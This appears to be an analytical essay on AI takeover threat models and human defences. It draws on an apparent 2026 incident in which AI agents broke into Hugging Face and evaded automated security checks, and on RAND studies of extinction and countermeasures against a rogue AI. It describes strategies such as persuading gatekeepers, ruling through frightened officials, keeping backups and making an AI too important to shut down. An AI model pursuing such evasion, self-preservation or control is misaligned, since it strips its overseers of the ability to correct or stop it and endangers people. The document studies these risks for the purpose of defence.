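On a hopeful reading, the events of 2026 show that people respond well once something alarms them. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, and OpenAI says it did not affect its own customers' data. Yet within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the company had paused some of its training, competitors had signed an accord, and two rival governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. An attack that killed people would presumably bring a much stronger response.

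All of this depended on people finding out. The agents often tried to evade automated security checks, but they did little to hide from humans. They filled a company's servers with messages and knocked out a service that its staff used. OpenAI could also read much of their reasoning afterwards. It still took weeks to see what they were doing, and an AI that was trying to hide would make fewer such mistakes. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

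Competition would also help a hidden opponent more than an open one. A company can justify a pause to its investors after an attack, and its rivals may feel pressure to pause too, but pausing earlier would mean giving up part of its lead because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate. None of the responses in 2026 shows that companies or governments would do that for long. The pessimistic reading is therefore the better guide to a patient AI like the one Karnofsky describes.

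But hiding would also make it harder for AIs to work together. The agents in July succeeded largely because they constantly wrote to each other in the open, sharing discoveries, assigning work and persuading each other to take risks. Most of this left a record that people could read. AIs that avoided leaving one would lose much of what made those agents effective, unless they were similar enough to make the same choices without communicating. The July agents could always ask one another what to do, so their success is little evidence of how well copies would coordinate without communicating.

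## What an attacker would need and what defenders could hold

Even AIs that coordinated perfectly would need electricity, computers and a way to act in the physical world, all of which people now supply. A misaligned AI would have to keep people supplying them or find a replacement, and people would try to protect the systems it needed.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes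 to the climate, not whether it would want to.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive. The researchers found disease harder to rule out. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The clearest threat came from certain greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, which industry could make in large enough amounts to leave nowhere habitable. But the researchers thought it unclear how AI would help anyone do this.

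They concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements:

1. It would have to aim at human extinction.
2. It would have to control key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles.
3. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.
4. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to finish.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to. He still expects extinction to be very hard to cause.

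This is less reassuring about takeover, because an AI that wanted control would not need to hunt down the last few thousand survivors, and the survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence might use a method nobody at RAND had thought of. But any method eventually has to work through physical systems, and an AI that got rid of people would have to manage without them. The second and third requirements are therefore useful well beyond the three scenarios.

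### Electricity, chips and repairs

AI depends on people to run the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers expected that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if a pandemic killed enough people. Even with everyone's cooperation, American data centres have trouble getting enough reliable electricity, according to RAND.

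An AI's supplies of chips and electricity would run out at very different speeds. If a tenth of its remaining servers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. A gas-fired power station, however, stops soon after its gas is cut off. An AI could therefore survive for years without new chips, but it would need a secure source of electricity from the first day. Solar panels and batteries might be enough for a few copies, but not for hundreds of millions.

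Some critics of the fear of AI take comfort from this dependence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an article by Blake Richards and others, who think a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people as much as people need the plants that make their oxygen. This is a strange comparison to find comforting, because plants have no say in what people do, even though people have a reason to keep them alive.

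Robots could eventually end an AI's dependence on people. The RAND researchers thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. In late 2026, people still do most of the skilled repair work in power stations and chip factories, where a machine that handles common faults well can fail on an unusual one. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) urge preparation for converging advances in robotics and AI. One reason to prepare early is that building robots requires factories, while better software can reach every robot of the same type in a day. The number of robots already at work may therefore matter more than their current skill.

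### Ruling through people

An AI that kept people at work would need far less machinery. It could leave the engineers in the power stations and concentrate on controlling whoever gives them orders, much as the Spaniards in Mexico left local rulers in place and collected the tribute. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a crude way to begin, in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population to show what it can do and frightens everyone else into submission. A less violent AI might pay people, or take over through officials who thought they were still in charge.

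Workers who keep an AI's electricity on can also turn it off. Human dictators have the same problem, since they rely on soldiers and officials who could remove them by acting together. They often survive because nobody who wants to rebel knows who else would join. An AI that could read everyone's messages might be very good at keeping people from finding out.

An AI that every government obeyed would still not have overpowered humanity if the engineers it depended on could end its rule by all stopping work. It would have overpowered humanity once it had robots to replace them or could reliably stop them from acting together. Ruling through people is therefore an easier way to start a takeover, but it leaves the AI vulnerable for longer.

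Swoboda and colleagues doubt that dependence on people would restrain a superintelligence. They expect it to get resources by trading on financial markets, manipulating public opinion and breaking into important systems. But these methods draw on a human economy, and money can buy chips only while somebody makes them. The objection is a good reason to think an AI could rule through people, but not that it could soon do without them.

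### Knowing and doing

An AI that used human helpers might have to teach them unfamiliar work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

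| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, so the trial was much too small for success rates this low. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of them completed the step. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks improbable.

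The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Growing cells involves judging by eye whether they are healthy, which is easier to learn from a video than from text. For another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice was unlikely to notice. By the eighth week, the people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

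AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On several tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or outperformed them. Someone who looked only at those results would have expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than it did.

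The trial has limits as a guide to late 2026. It used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only when the trial was more than halfway through. METR's figures imply that Claude Mythos Preview, less than a year later, could do software tasks more than four times as long as GPT-5 could. Newer models might also be better teachers, particularly if they can watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. On the other hand, the novices skipped some of the hardest parts of a real project because Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory and supplies.

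An AI planning a takeover could also hire experienced technicians instead of novices. The technicians would need much less teaching, but would be much more likely to recognise what they were making.

### Breaking into computers

Software has no such gap between knowing and doing, because an AI that can write a working attack can also run it. That makes computer security the easiest part of the conflict to measure. A tester can build a simulated network, have an AI attack it and count the steps it completes. The UK AI Security Institute uses one such test with 32 steps.

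With no second attempts, the odds on a test that long would be:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 32 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore turn almost certain failure into likely success. Developers who saw one model fail nearly every time could be surprised when the next one succeeds. Real attackers can usually retry a failed step, so they could succeed with less reliable models than the table suggests.

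In a simulated network with no defenders, an AI can act conspicuously without being caught, but in a real company someone might notice. If each step carried a 5% chance of detection, an attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time. Tests with one AI and a fixed budget also don't measure what hundreds of cooperating agents could do, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents lost their access within about two days, so breaking in doesn't guarantee that an attacker can stay in.

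Defenders can use the same models, and if they get them first, they can look for flaws in their own programs before attackers do. This was one reason OpenAI gave a small group early access to the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that defenders take 60 days to find a flaw, 20 to fix it and 30 to install the fix. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls from 110 days to 38, 30 of them for installation. A hospital or power company may have to wait to install a fix until it can safely stop a machine. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

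How much the slowest defenders matter depends on what the AI is trying to do. If 99% of a million machines have a security fix, the 10,000 without it are plenty for an AI that only needs to run a few copies of itself. An AI that needs to control a particular power grid gains nothing from those machines unless some of them give it access to that grid.

### When attacking is cheaper

The offence-defence balance is whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources when both sides have the same technology. AI could shift it in different directions in different fields, so an AI might find it hard to attack software but easy to attack people's bodies, or the reverse.

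In software, defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search a program before releasing it, and one fix can protect every copy. Each flaw they remove is also one that attackers can no longer use. But programmers keep adding new ones. If they add the same number each month and defenders remove a fixed share of those that remain, the number settles at

flaws remaining = flaws added each month ÷ share removed each month

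If a program gained 100 new flaws a month and defenders removed a tenth of the total each month, it would settle at 1,000 flaws. If AI let defenders remove half each month, it would settle at 200. If AI also tripled the amount of new code, and the new flaws with it, the program would settle at 600. AI could therefore favour attackers while old flaws are still common and favour defenders after that, provided people don't use it to write code faster than they can check it.

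Biology looks worse for defenders. A disease copies itself, so an attacker needs almost no extra effort for each additional victim, while defenders may have to make and deliver a vaccine for each person they protect, which they couldn't do overnight for eight billion people. Buterin's proposals for cleaner air and faster detection are attractive partly because they could be in place before anyone knew what the disease was. For now, the attacker's difficulties are mostly in the laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI had not removed them for novices by mid-2025. If AI or robots did remove them, few of the remaining barriers would be as strong.

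As Karnofsky argued about biological weapons, an easy attack would not necessarily put an AI in control. An AI that seized a power station would have to defend it against people and perhaps other AIs, using whatever defences the technology allowed. It would struggle to keep what it had taken if attacking were easy for everyone.

### Locks and guards against a superintelligence

Another RAND paper proposes that practical safeguards could protect important systems from an AI of any intelligence. These include keeping computers off networks, limiting how much data can pass in or out, and encryption. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports the attempt but notes that people have already beaten several of these measures. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, infected machines that had no internet connection. If people could do this, a superintelligence probably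 could too.

The post also describes Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played a superintelligence and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers held firm. A single guard is therefore weak protection, and RAND suggests requiring several people to act together before anyone can bypass a control. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of five people, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. If it could try in 1,000 places, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 27%. The calculation also fails if one trick works on everyone, since five people who all believe the same forged order are hardly safer than one.

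If these safeguards worked, they would protect people from any dangerous AI, whoever built it and whatever its goals. That is a large advantage over making an AI safe at its developer, which does nothing about a different AI that a careless or malicious group runs elsewhere. But according to the post, governments are unlikely to do the work while many officials see no need for it. Securing existing systems also doesn't help against a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

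### After an AI has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice if prevention failed. In the paper's scenario, a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would hit electronics and power grids with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and nobody could find out how well without trying. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

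The pulses would wreck much of the equipment that people needed to keep fighting, so Vermeer says the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity. An AI that still relied on the public power grid would suffer badly, but people could stop it in less destructive ways, such as cutting off its data centres. An AI with backups and its own shielded robots might recover sooner than people did.

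Defenders could also try to shut down the internet. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the top level of its naming system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI could bypass that system by using the addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks a complete shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful. A partial one would slow the AI's spread without removing it, and people would have to organise the rest of their defence without the internet.

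The third response is to send other AI programs after the hostile AI. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power it needed. Others would hunt it down and delete it. These hunter programs could have dedicated data centres, while the hostile AI might have to steal processing power from scattered machines. But a hunter program independent enough to win might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks this response is more likely to work than the other two, though it is still speculative.

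He concludes that existing tools would probably not be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they would not reach an AI everywhere. Switching off the largest data centres might not eliminate the AI, but it could still leave it much weaker, since a large population of copies needs hardware that is hard to hide. Governments that did this would also lose the AI tools that ran in the same buildings.

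### How many chances people would have

Some people expect humanity to stop a dangerous AI long before it reaches that stage. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. People could decide not to build a superintelligence. If they built one, they could keep control of the resources it needed, stop short of a fully automated economy, deny it access to weapons, or turn it off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would switch off the computers, though he has since become more worried about AI.

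The argument is strongest if the opportunities to stop the AI are independent of each other. If people had five opportunities and a 50% chance of acting on each, they would stop the AI 97% of the time. But the same mistake could ruin all five. If there were a 40% chance that nobody recognised the danger until too late, the figure would fall to 58%, and adding more opportunities could never raise it above 60%. OpenAI's failure to understand several warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggests that such a mistake is a serious possibility.

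Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unpromising because a superintelligence would expect people to use them. It could keep backups in many places, or make itself so important to banks and power grids that turning it off would do great damage. This argument is persuasive for a superintelligence, but much less so for an AI of roughly human ability, which might plan its backups badly or trust the wrong person to look after them. Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the decision not to build a superintelligence at all, though developers would have to recognise what they were about to build and agree to stop. None of the leading companies joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, but only after its agents had caused trouble.

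Governments are not well prepared to recognise the danger either. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. In another RAND project, *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker proved central to the international response. A government that blamed a rival country in the first week might have started a conflict with it before learning that AI agents were responsible.

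AI companies are now building kill switches for systems that get out of control. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Tests on cooperative models can show that a switch works mechanically. To learn whether it would work against an uncooperative one, developers would have to let a capable model try to avoid it, in a setting secure enough that its success would do no harm.
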